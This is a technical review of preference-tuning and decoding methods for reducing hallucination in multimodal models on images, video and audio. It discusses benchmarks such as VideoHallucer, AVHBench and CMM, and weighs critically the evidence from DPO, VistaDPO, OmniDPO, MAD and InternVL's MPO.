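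Whether easy pairs caused the losses is less clear. On pairs held out from training, plain DPO widened the margin faster for easy pairs than for hard ones, but that would happen even if general ability survived. Removing the easiest half of the training pairs was a more direct test. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 56.3% on GQA but fell from 57.7% to 52.2% on SEED-Bench. If easy pairs were the whole explanation, both should have improved. Some of the loss on GQA might also come from wordier answers that don't match the short reference answers.

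### Getting text ability back

Preference tuning can also repair damage from an earlier stage of training. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Vicuna, the language model it was built on. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to text-only requests, Vicuna scored 6.57 out of 10 and LLaVA 5.99. The researchers suspect that visual question-answering data is too narrow to maintain skills such as writing and coding.

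LLaVA wrote four answers to each of about 5,000 questions with images, and Gemini rated them for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was the one rated best, and the rejected answer had to score at least 2 points lower in total. The table compares DPO on these pairs with two kinds of imitation. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older model.

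| Version | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, text only | 6.57 | 81.4 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.99 | 79.3 | 67.4 |
| Imitation of Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 65.4 |
| Imitation of LLaVA's best answers | 6.22 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 66.8 |

DPO did best on both text tests and lost only 0.6 points on MMBench. Training on preference pairs that all included images also improved answers to text-only requests. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of tuning changes how a model presents its answers more than what it knows. Neither text test measures lost factual knowledge, and GPT-4 may have preferred longer answers.

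Another experiment casts doubt on the exact size of the gain. Li and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which should have left the labels with no information about quality. The tuned model still scored 6.26, 0.27 above untuned LLaVA. Some of this may be noise, because the test has only 160 answers and they ran it once. DPO's lead over Vicuna is even smaller, at 0.16, so "recovered" is a safer description than "surpassed".

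LLaVA-RLHF scored 60.1% on MMBench, up from 57.5% for LLaVA-SFT+, the model it was tuned from. They claim that it suffered a much larger loss, from 67.4% to 60.1%, but they use the wrong starting point.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found that two of them, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, hallucinated more on AMBER than their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reasoning models also attended less to the picture and more to the text.

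This comparison can't show that long reasoning itself is the cause, because the models also had extra training. The earlier PVFH-Bench result is better evidence, since switching on reasoning in the same models made them less accurate on false-premise questions. Long reasoning can therefore increase hallucination on some questions, but neither result shows that it always does.

Fang and colleagues also found that when the reasoning contained no hallucination, the answer almost never did. They treat this as evidence that better reasoning would prevent false answers. That is plausible, but an easy picture could also make both the reasoning and the answer correct.

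C3PO first removes the 10% of reasoning tokens that a scoring model rates least informative, and trains the model to imitate the shortened version. Qwen3-VL then corrects the original reasoning using the picture and the reference answer, and the corrected reasoning becomes the chosen example. The rejected examples are the model's original outputs, outputs written with part of the picture masked, and outputs written under instructions to rely on what is usually true. One DPO loss compares only the reasoning, and another compares the reasoning and answer together.

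The table shows the results for five models with 7 billion parameters each. Higher scores are better on AMBER's yes/no questions. CHAIRs is the share of 300 descriptions that mention an object absent from the image, so lower is better.

| Model | AMBER, untuned | AMBER, RLAIF-V | AMBER, OPA-DPO | AMBER, C3PO | CHAIRs, untuned → C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 81.9% | 36.7% → 35.0% |
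| Orsta-R1 | 82.9% | 83.1% | 83.6% | 84.6% | 40.7% → 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 83.3% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 44.0% → 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 84.4% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 85.6% | 37.0% → 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 82.3% | 82.3% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 41.7% → 38.0% |

C3PO improved every model slightly. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO, which were not designed for reasoning models, sometimes made them a little worse. Each CHAIRs result is weak evidence on its own, since even Orsta-R1's improvement is only 16 descriptions.

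On POPE, the gains came mostly from noticing more real objects. ThinkLite's accuracy and F1 on the popular split imply that it missed about 85 fewer of the 1,500 objects that were present. They also imply that it wrongly reported about 7 more absent objects, so its perception improved but its hallucination in the strict sense did not decrease.

For Orsta-R1, removing the loss on reasoning alone raised CHAIRs from 35.3% to 37.3%, and removing the loss on reasoning and answer together raised it to 39.7%. Tuning the reasoning therefore seems to help, but tuning the full output matters at least as much. Fang and colleagues report that Orsta-R1 mostly kept or improved its general ability on MME and MMBench.

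### What seems to decide the outcome

Controlled comparisons suggest that the difficulty of the pairs matters. DA-DPO scored 3.7 to 16.9 points higher than plain DPO on SEED-Bench at each of four values of β. On GQA, plain DPO scored slightly higher at the two highest values, so DA-DPO's weighting doesn't protect every ability.

A stronger drift penalty can help preserve other abilities, but not reliably. Raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0.2 to 0.4 improved plain DPO's SEED-Bench accuracy from 47.9% to 55.4%, still far below the base model's 66.1%, and its GQA score hardly changed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which a weaker penalty generally helped, until it became so weak that the model gave extreme probabilities to a few tokens and its performance collapsed.

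The source of the answers used for tuning also matters. In Nam and Jeong's comparison, tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B with its own answers raised its average on the three general tests from 39.5% to 43.5%, while tuning it with answers from stronger models raised the average to between 41.1% and 42.1%.

The effect of model size is still unclear. In *DA-DPO*, plain DPO lowered the GQA score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA less than that of the 7-billion-parameter one (2.1 points against 16.7), but lowered its SEED-Bench score more (14.0 against 8.3). The two models also came from different training runs.

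Longer training may do more damage. Plain DPO on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback or LLaVA-RLHF lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA and SEED-Bench scores by 1.3 to 2.6 points, much less than the 180,000 BPO pairs did, but the pairs also differed. A proper test would save the model at several points during one training run and measure its general ability each time.

The evidence on data mix is similarly indirect. Wang and colleagues made preference pairs from varied instruction data to broaden tuning beyond hallucination, and they report that their method improved Qwen2-VL-7B on hallucination, visual questions and text understanding. In the LLaVA-RLHF experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with the 13B reward model lowered the 7B model's MMBench score from 52.1% to 48.9%, while the full method lowered it only to 51.4%. The full method's reward for correct multiple-choice answers may have helped preserve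 that skill, but no experiment tested it separately.

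## Video and audio: the tests and the results of tuning

With video and audio, models can make errors that no test on photographs can catch, such as reporting events in the wrong order or naming a sound that isn't on the recording. Most tests for these errors use yes/no questions, as POPE does for images, but many present them in pairs.

### Paired questions about video

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 1,800 questions about 948 videos. The questions come in pairs, with a basic question about something the video shows and a "hallucinated" question about something it doesn't. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

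| Question, in short | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| According to the video, should we drain the fat and put the meat in a bowl? | Yes |
| According to the video, should we fill the shells and add sour cream, cheese and lettuce? | No |

Filling the shells is a plausible step, but the researchers had cut it from the end of the lesson. A model that relies on general knowledge about tacos will answer yes to both questions and get no credit for the pair. A model that always answers yes gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets about 25% right. *ELV-Halluc* (2026), a test for long videos, uses pairs for the same reason.

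The pairs also test time order. If a video shows a woman parking her bicycle and then entering a bakery, the basic question could ask whether she parks before she goes in, and the hallucinated one whether she goes in before she parks. Other pairs ask whether an event comes at the beginning or the end of the video, or which of two events lasts longer.

The table shows percent accuracy. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for EVA, a system that first searches a video for the relevant moment. The other results come from Wang and colleagues.

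| Model | Basic | Hallucinated | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChatGPT | 92.8 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| PLLaVA-7B | 75.1 | 55.5 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B | 62.5 | 60.9 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 74.2 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 68.8 | 49.6 |
| EVA | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| People | 90.0 | 88.8 | 85.0 |

VideoChatGPT answered yes to nearly every question, so it did better than people on the basic questions but got almost none of the pairs right. EVA showed a milder version of this bias in 2026. It beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by almost 14 points on basic questions but did worse on pairs.

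Questions about time were especially hard. Gemini-1.5-Pro correctly answered 52.0% of the pairs about objects and their relations but only 18.5% of those about time, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. PLLaVA-7B scored 60.0% and 23.5%. A model falls below 25% when it tends to give the same answer to both questions in a pair.

Some of the other categories barely require video. When Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, an image model, only the middle frame of each video, it got 61.5% of the object pairs right, slightly more than PLLaVA-7B did with the whole video. A model's average over all the categories can therefore rise even if the model gets no better at tracking events, so papers should report the time category separately.

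### Unusual events

*EventHallusion* (2024) tests whether models report what usually happens instead of what the video shows. In one of its videos, a sheep rides a skateboard. According to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), the test has 397 videos in three groups:

- Entire: 109 videos that show a rare event throughout.
- Mix: 193 videos that alternate between common and rare events.
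- Misleading: 95 videos with questions that suggest an event that doesn't happen.

Models answer 409 two-choice questions and write 302 open-ended descriptions of the Entire and Mix videos. A language model checks each description against a written note of the event. This keeps scoring simple but covers only that event, so a description could report the sheep correctly, invent a crowd, and still pass.

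*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) is a larger test of 5,002 videos. It pairs videos that look different but have similar meanings, because the image encoders in these models often fail to tell such videos apart. The questions cover actions, the order of events and changes of scene.

### Long videos and missing content

In a long video, a model can also go wrong by examining the wrong moment. Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,522 questions about videos with a median length of 26 minutes, where the evidence for an answer typically lasted about 10 seconds. They varied only which part of the video each system received. The table shows percent accuracy.

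| Part of the video supplied | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The segment with the evidence | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| The segment the system chose itself | 34.1 | 35.9 | – |
| The whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| A random segment of the same length | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |

Accuracy was 17 to 18 points higher with the right segment than with a random one. Removing or replacing half of the frames within the right segment changed accuracy by at most about 5 points. Frames from elsewhere in the same video did more harm than missing frames, presumably because they supplied convincing evidence for a wrong answer.

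This limits what preference tuning can achieve on long videos, because a preference pair that contrasts two answers to the same frames can teach a model to read those frames better but doesn't teach the system to choose other frames. Even with the right segment, all three systems got more than half of the questions wrong, so choosing better frames would not be enough either.

Gong and colleagues also found that the video did not support 42 to 65% of the correct answers. Accuracy on yes/no or multiple-choice questions can therefore overstate how well a model uses a video, as it can with photographs.

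ARGUS tests free descriptions and gives one score for invented content and another for omissions, with lower scores being better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.2 for inventions and 81.6 for omissions. Video-R1, which builds on Qwen2.5-VL and adds step-by-step reasoning, scored 66.2 and 83.6. ARGUS could show whether a tuned model has only learned to say less, but none of the three main tuning experiments below used it.

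### LLaVA-Hound-DPO and a judge that reads captions

Showing a judge model many frames from every video is expensive. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, had the judge read a detailed caption instead:

1. GPT-4V looked at ten evenly spaced frames from each video and wrote the caption.
2. ChatGPT wrote questions and reference answers from the caption.
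3. The model they were tuning answered each of 20,000 questions six times.
4. ChatGPT compared each answer with the caption and the reference answer, and gave it a score from 1 to 5.
5. An answer that scored 3 or more became the chosen one, and an answer below 3 became the rejected one.

This produced about 17,000 preference pairs for less than $20, not counting the captions. The LLaVA-RLHF project had paid $3,000 for human labels on fewer image pairs.

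Average accuracy on three video question-answering tests rose from 62.7% after instruction tuning to 70.8% after DPO. ChatGPT marked these tests too, and the DPO model's score rose to 77.6% and 82.0% when two other versions of ChatGPT were used. The gain from DPO was between 7 and 10 points with every version.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote their own tests, with longer answers that ChatGPT judged from captions. On questions about the MSVD video collection, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 73.6%, but the average score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12 out of 5. A score of 3 counted as correct, so many answers may have improved just enough to reach that threshold. The training pairs used the same threshold, so the model was trained for this measure.

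Training on the model's own answers seems to have mattered. When Zhang and colleagues treated the reference answers as chosen and the model's answers as rejected, accuracy fell by about 3 points compared with instruction tuning alone. As with images, a model may learn more from comparing its own better and worse answers than from answers with a different style.

### What the caption leaves out

Suppose a one-minute video shows the street outside the bakery. Ten evenly spaced frames are about six seconds apart, so a dog that runs past in three seconds may not appear in any of them. The caption then won't mention the dog, and the judge may mark down an answer that correctly mentions it.

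The frames also show little about movement and nothing about sound. Two frames of a woman beside a door don't reveal whether she is entering or leaving. If an answer mentions birdsong, the judge has no evidence for or against it.

A mistake in the caption is worse than an omission, because the question and the reference answer both come from that caption. If GPT-4V wrongly writes that the woman carries an umbrella, ChatGPT may generate a question about the umbrella and give higher scores to answers that describe it. The model would then learn the error, and a test made in the same way would count it as correct.

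Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by comparing it with GPT-4V, which was given video frames instead of the caption. They used 490 pairs of answers. Excluding ties, the two models preferred the same answer in just over 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between their scores was 0.47. This check probably misses the most serious errors, because GPT-4V was given only frames, not the full video, and had written the captions itself. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with people who watched the videos.

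### Results on hallucination tests

The original experiments did not include a dedicated hallucination test. In *VistaDPO*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later used two such tests to compare LLaVA-Hound-DPO with their own method. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | VideoHallucer, basic | VideoHallucer, hallucinated | VideoHallucer, both | EventHallusion, questions | EventHallusion, descriptions |
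|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |
| With Hound-DPO | 83.4 | 43.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 9.5 |
| With VistaDPO | 98.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 67.2 | 12.1 |
| PLLaVA | 75.1 | 55.5 | 38.1 | 60.6 | 6.1 |
| With Hound-DPO | 69.3 | 58.1 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 9.8 |
| With VistaDPO | 82.5 | 72.1 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 12.7 |

Hound-DPO made both models better at rejecting invented content and worse at confirming real content, which suggests that they shifted towards answering "no". For PLLaVA, the losses outweighed the gains, so it got slightly fewer pairs right than before. Accuracy on EventHallusion's Mix questions also fell sharply, from 57.5% to 15.5% for Video-LLaVA.

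DPO may not be responsible for all of this. The question-answering scores that Huang and colleagues list for Video-LLaVA with Hound-DPO are identical to those of the released LLaVA-Hound-DPO model. That model had also been trained on 900,000 video captions and a large amount of new instruction data before DPO.

Huang and colleagues write that Hound-DPO made both models' descriptions on EventHallusion worse, but their figures show a small improvement for each. Every version still described events poorly. The best, PLLaVA with VistaDPO, described the event correctly in only about 38 of 302 cases.

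### Pairs made from other clips and masked frames

VistaDPO starts from 7,200 questions about 3,878 videos. People had labelled the videos to show when and where the relevant events and objects appear. Each question has a correct answer and two kinds of rejected answer. One kind fits the video but gets something wrong, such as the order of events, and the other is unrelated to the video.

The method also compares different visual inputs, much as mDPO does with pictures:

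- The whole video is paired with an unrelated one.
- The part that shows the event is paired with a part of the same video that doesn't.
- A key frame is paired with a copy in which a mask covers the important object.

In each case, training favours the input that supports the answer. An additional term compares the answers word by word to catch small errors, such as "before" instead of "after".

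Unlike Hound-DPO, VistaDPO improved accuracy on both basic and hallucinated questions, so a shift towards answering "no" can't explain its gains. Both models also scored higher on four general tests of video question answering. Video-LLaVA's average rating for detail in captions stayed at 2.9 out of 5, which is some evidence that the tuned model didn't simply say less.

The full method raised Video-LLaVA's pair accuracy from 17.8% to 54.3%, a gain of 36.5 points. Much of that gain came from the data, since ordinary DPO on the same questions raised accuracy by 20.3 points, to 38.1%. Removing only the comparison between parts of the same video lowered the full method's score by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with fewer than 1,000 pairs.

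Huang and colleagues also tried reversing videos to make the rejected input, and report that this worked much better than using an unrelated video (67.2% against 54.3%). These figures match the full method's scores on EventHallusion and VideoHallucer in the table above, so the comparison may mix up two tests and is weak evidence for reversing videos during training.

One test uses videos from VideoHallucer's time category, played backwards, with the correct answers changed to match. Video-LLaVA and Hound-DPO lost much of their accuracy on the reversed videos, while VistaDPO lost only a little. A model that had memorised the usual order of events would fail this test, so the result suggests that VistaDPO improved the model's use of time order.

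Other evidence on tuned video models is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO's low bias towards "yes" to preference tuning, but they compare it with Video-LLaVA, a different model, not with its own untuned version. In *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version scored 45.3% and the 34-billion-parameter version 46.8%, so size made little difference. *AVC-DPO* (2025) tunes a model on 711 pairs about space and 1,280 about time, but evaluates it on detailed captioning, not on a dedicated hallucination test.

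### Asking about sounds that are not there

Tests of sound can use the same kind of question as POPE, such as "Is there birdsong in the recording?" Harder versions ask about a sound that something else in the input suggests. In an example from *AVCD*, by Jung, Jang and Chung, a video shows a guitar while a violin plays on the soundtrack, and the model reports an acoustic guitar.

Two tests from 2024 cover such cases. AVHBench has separate questions about sounds that the picture suggests and visible things that the sound suggests. For example, if a hammer is visible but silent, a model should say no when asked whether it can hear the hammer.

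The Curse of Multi-Modalities (CMM) asks two questions about each recording, one about something present and one about something absent. It reports two scores:

perception accuracy = correct "yes" answers / questions whose answer is yes

hallucination resistance = correct "no" answers / questions whose answer is no

CMM uses perception accuracy to detect missed content and hallucination resistance to detect invented content. Three of its six categories test whether models rely too much on the picture, the sound or familiar wording. The other three test whether models make false associations between kinds of input, and one of these covers only sound and language.

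*OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before any tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni had a perception accuracy of 91.7% and a hallucination resistance of 70.2%. MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 88.1% and 63.9%. In the category for sound and language, MiniCPM-o-2.6 recognised 95.0% of what was present but rejected only 53.0% of what was absent. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

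### Preference tuning with sound

OmniDPO applies the idea behind mDPO to sound as well as pictures. Chen and colleagues made 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 short videos. An audio model, Qwen2-Audio, described each soundtrack. Qwen2.5-VL, which can't process sound, then answered a question twice, once with the video and the description and once with the video alone. The answer based on both became the chosen one, and the other became the rejected one.

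The training loss has three parts:

L = L(DPO) + L(video) + L(audio)

L(DPO) compares the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. L(video) compares the chosen answer's probability with the original video and with a noisy copy, and L(audio) does the same for the soundtrack. For example, if the chosen answer says that someone is speaking, L(audio) penalises the model for giving that answer the same probability when noise covers the soundtrack.

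The table shows the rates of the two kinds of error on AVHBench before and after tuning. Both rates follow from the published accuracy and recall if "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, which fits the published yes ratios.

| Model | Questions about | Says yes when it is absent | Says no when it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Visible things | 40.3% → 9.9% | 11.4% → 21.3% |
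| Qwen2.5-Omni | Sounds | 63.6% → 39.9% | 1.2% → 5.1% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Visible things | 29.5% → 27.5% | 21.3% → 18.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Sounds | 33.0% → 27.3% | 21.4% → 19.3% |

After tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni reported far fewer things that weren't there but missed more of what was. It had said yes too often before tuning, so simply making it more reluctant to say yes would also have raised its accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't test how much of the gain that shift alone could reproduce, although Lee did so for images. MiniCPM-o-2.6 started with a better balance, and it made fewer errors of both kinds after tuning. Its accuracy rose by only 2.2 points for visible things and 3.9 for sounds, but these gains are probably a better guide to how much perception improved than Qwen2.5-Omni's.

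Ordinary DPO on the same answers did not help Qwen2.5-Omni much. Its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 71.7% for visible things and rose from 67.6% to 68.7% for sounds. The full method reached 84.4% and 77.5%, so the comparisons with noisy inputs account for most of the gain on this test.

Training on only one kind of input can make hallucination worse. With the video term alone, Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination resistance in CMM's sound and language category fell from 78.0% to 63.0%. With both terms, it rose to 83.5%.

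On CMM as a whole, OmniDPO raised Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination resistance from 70.2% to 74.7% and its perception accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3%. Ordinary DPO reached 73.3% and 92.8%, so OmniDPO's extra terms added little. MiniCPM-o-2.6's hallucination resistance fell from 34.5% to 32.5% in the category where sound misleads the model, although Chen and colleagues say that every category improved.

The training data share a weakness with LLaVA-Hound-DPO, because the model that wrote the chosen answers never heard the soundtrack. If Qwen2-Audio missed a car horn or reported birdsong that wasn't there, the chosen answer could repeat the mistake. Random noise may also be too easy to recognise. With images, wrong pictures that resembled the right ones worked better than unrelated ones, so a different but plausible soundtrack might work better than noise.

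### The boat and the splash

In August 2026, news reports described a model that, when shown a boat, reports the sound of water that isn't on the recording. One was Antipov's (2026) *Нейросеть смотрит на лодку — и слышит плеск воды, которого нет* ("A neural network looks at a boat and hears a splash that isn't there"). KAIST's *Prof. Yong Man Ro’s Research Team Develops Two Core Technologies* identifies the underlying research as *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

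The example is a video of a man standing in front of a boat. In the untuned model's description, he demonstrates a fish finder and a fish can be heard splashing. With MAD, the description covers the man, the boat, a box of tools and a cooler. This is more accurate, but it doesn't mention any sound, so it doesn't show whether the model has become better at recognizing sounds.

MAD, short for Modality-Adaptive Decoding, changes how the model picks each word and involves no preference tuning. It first asks the model whether the question requires audio, video or both, and turns the probabilities of the three replies into weights wₐ, wᵥ and wₐᵥ. At each step, the model then scores the possible next words four times, with the picture, the sound, both or neither left intact. *CAD* (2026), which builds on MAD, points out that the result is a single weighted sum. Written out, it is

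score = (2 + 2γwₐᵥ) · both + (1 + γ(wₐ − wₐᵥ)) · sound + (1 + γ(wᵥ − wₐᵥ)) · picture − γ(wₐ + wᵥ) · neither

where γ, set to 2.5, controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a user asks whether there is a splash, and the weights are 0.8 for audio, 0.1 for video and 0.1 for both. The table uses invented values for how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" in each case.

| Input left intact | Preference for "yes" | Multiplier | Contribution |
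|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sound only | −2.0 | 2.75 | −5.5 |
| Picture only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | −2.25 | −1.1 |

The total is about −2.1, so the model answers "no", although it would have answered "yes" from the ordinary input. The soundtrack-only version gets the largest multiplier because the question is about sound.

On the three CMM categories that test over-reliance on one kind of input, MAD raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 73.5% to 81.3% for VideoLLaMA2-AV. Equal weights already brought VideoLLaMA2-AV to 79.4%, so most of its gain didn't depend on asking the model which inputs were needed. Chung and colleagues chose γ using 100 examples from each dataset, which may slightly inflate the results.

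The next table compares MAD with OmniDPO on AVHBench, using percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Version | Sounds suggested by the picture | Visible things suggested by the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, tested by Chen and colleagues | 67.6 | 74.1 |
| OmniDPO | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| Untuned, tested by Chung and colleagues | 73.0 | 80.7 |
| AVCD | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| MAD | 78.7 | 84.4 |

OmniDPO shows a larger gain than MAD, but the two methods end at almost the same level. The untuned model scored about 6 points higher in one study than in the other, so the test set-up has a large effect and the gains aren't directly comparable. These results give no clear reason to prefer tuning to a change in decoding. However, MAD needs more computation for each answer because it makes four calculations for every word, while a tuned model needs no more than it did before tuning.

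Chung and colleagues checked MAD's effect on general ability in only one model, VideoLLaMA2-AV, which improved by 0.5 to 2.3 points on three ordinary tests of questions about video and sound. They report only overall accuracy on the hallucination tests, so it's unclear whether MAD causes models to miss more real sounds.

### How the evidence compares with that for images

The evidence for video and audio is much more limited than for images. The preference methods in *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* are mostly for images, and research groups have tested many of those on the same base model. The three main experiments here used different data and tests, and the only overlap is that two of them involve Video-LLaVA.

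| Method | Dedicated hallucination tests in the original study | Check for missing content | Check of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | None | Only within an overall score | Video questions |
| VistaDPO | VideoHallucer, EventHallusion | Rating for detail in captions | Video questions, captions |
| OmniDPO | AVHBench, CMM | Recall on yes/no questions | MMAU (audio), MMMU (images) |

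General ability is the best-covered area. OmniDPO raised the average score on MMAU and MMMU by 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% for MiniCPM-o-2.6, and VistaDPO also improved performance on ordinary video questions. None of these studies reports a test of text-only ability in its main results.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of human evaluation. People labelled VistaDPO's training data, but none of the three studies' main results include human checks for errors in the tuned model's free-form answers. For images, such checks showed much smaller gains than the automatic tests did. The gains on video and audio could also be smaller if people checked the answers.

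Missing content has also received less attention than in the image studies. Recall on yes/no questions measures whether a model denies that a sound is present when asked, but not whether it would mention the sound in a description. No study here compares a tuned model with its base model at equal coverage. A useful next experiment would have both models describe the same videos with the soundtrack on, and have people mark the invented and missing events in each description.

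## What developers report about their released models

Research groups ran most of the experiments described so far, usually on small open models. The developers of widely used models could measure the effect of preference tuning more directly, because they have versions of the model from just before and just after that stage. Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners have published such a comparison for InternVL, an open-weight family. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, mostly compare finished models with each other.

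### How mixed preference optimization works

InternVL's preference stage uses mixed preference optimization (MPO), which Wang, Chen and colleagues developed mainly to improve reasoning (*Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2024). They had noticed that InternVL2-8B scored lower on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, when it reasoned first (56.8%) than when it answered directly (58.3%). They attribute the drop to instruction tuning, which trains a model to continue correct text. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to make them.

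InternVL2 models wrote the answers for more than 3 million preference pairs, which the researchers built in two ways:

- About 2.5 million pairs come from questions with a known answer. The model answers several times. A response that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen one, and a response that is wrong or has no clear final answer becomes the rejected one.
- About 750,000 pairs come from open questions. The model answers with the picture, and the researchers cut off the second half of its answer. The model then completes the text without the picture. The original is the chosen answer and the new version the rejected one.

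For the bakery photograph, a description might begin "A woman in a green raincoat is standing" and, after the image is removed, continue "at a bus stop with her umbrella". Pairing this with the original description contrasts the model's output with and without the image. But nobody checks that the original is accurate, and the two descriptions may differ only slightly. In one published example, a user asks where a woman is. Both answers say a public park, and the rejected one differs only in giving vaguer reasons.

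MPO adds two terms to the DPO loss:

L = w₁ · L(DPO) + w₂ · L(quality) + w₃ · L(generation)

L(quality) = −log σ(r⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − r⁻)

L(generation) = −(1/n) log π(y⁺ | x)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards β log(π / π₀) of the chosen and rejected answers, δ is a moving average of earlier rewards, n is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and the weights w balance the loss terms. The quality term depends on whether each answer's reward, taken separately, is above or below δ. The generation term is the ordinary imitation loss.

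The imitation loss rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable. This guards against the problem in the earlier DPO example, where the loss fell even though both answers became less probable. The quality term can't reliably prevent that problem, because δ may fall along with the two rewards. In the researchers' tests, training with DPO alone on large datasets could lead to repetitive answers and poor reasoning, and adding the imitation loss allowed DPO and its variants to improve step-by-step answers.

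### InternVL2 before and after MPO

Wang and colleagues also trained a control version that only imitated the chosen answers. The table shows scores for InternVL2-8B when it answered directly and when it reasoned first.

| Version | POPE, direct | POPE, reasoning | MathVista, direct | MathVista, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before MPO | 86.9 | 82.9 | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| Imitation only | 86.5 | 84.0 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
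| MPO | 87.0 | 88.1 | 64.5 | 67.0 |

When the model answered directly, MPO hardly changed its POPE score. When the model reasoned first, MPO raised the score by 5.2 points, compared with 1.1 for imitation. Before tuning, reasoning had made the model worse at saying which objects were present, and MPO removed that disadvantage.

The researchers' headline gain of 8.7 points on MathVista compares the untuned model's direct answers with the tuned model's reasoned ones. When both models answer in the same style, the gain is 6.2 points for direct answers and 10.2 for reasoned ones. Imitating good answers accounts for 4.4 and 7.4 of those points, so contrasting good answers with bad ones added 1.8 and 2.8. On M3CoT, a test of reasoning in several subjects, the tuned model scored 79.2% with reasoning, and the version trained only by imitation scored 67.8%. MPO's training pairs included questions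 from the M3CoT dataset, so both scores are probably inflated.

There is less evidence on free-form hallucination. The average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.3 to 3.5 out of 6 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.8 to 4.2 for the 76-billion-parameter one. The main results don't include the share of flawed answers, which can stay the same while the average rises.

Wang and colleagues report the share of flawed answers on MMHal-Bench in a separate experiment, which used the prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V but replaced the rejected answers with completions written without the picture. That share fell from 40.6% to 31.3%, or from 39 answers to 30. Descriptions with a wrong object on Object HalBench fell from 18.4% to 7.6%. Tuning on RLAIF-V's own rejected answers gave similar results (32.3% and 7.3%), but making each pair took about 993 tokens, compared with 571 for the pairs that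 used the new completions. These results support the method that uses fewer tokens, but the model tested was tuned on different data from the released one.

MPO did little harm to text-only ability. The average score over 13 tests rose from 62.1 to 63.0 with MPO, while imitation left it at 62.0. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.2% to 71.0% with MPO.

### InternVL3.5, stage by stage

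The next published comparison, in *InternVL3.5* (2025), gives average scores on reasoning and mathematics after instruction tuning, after MPO, and after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The developers call the last two stages together Cascade RL. MPO raised the scores by up to 3.5%, and the further stage added more at every model size.

Other researchers have since measured hallucination at the same points. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested each version with 2,170 questions about objects, misleading instructions and factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of answers the researchers counted as hallucinated.

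| InternVL3.5 size | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After MPO | After Cascade RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 40.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| 14B | 40.8 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 41.4 |
| 38B | 39.2 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 38.8 |

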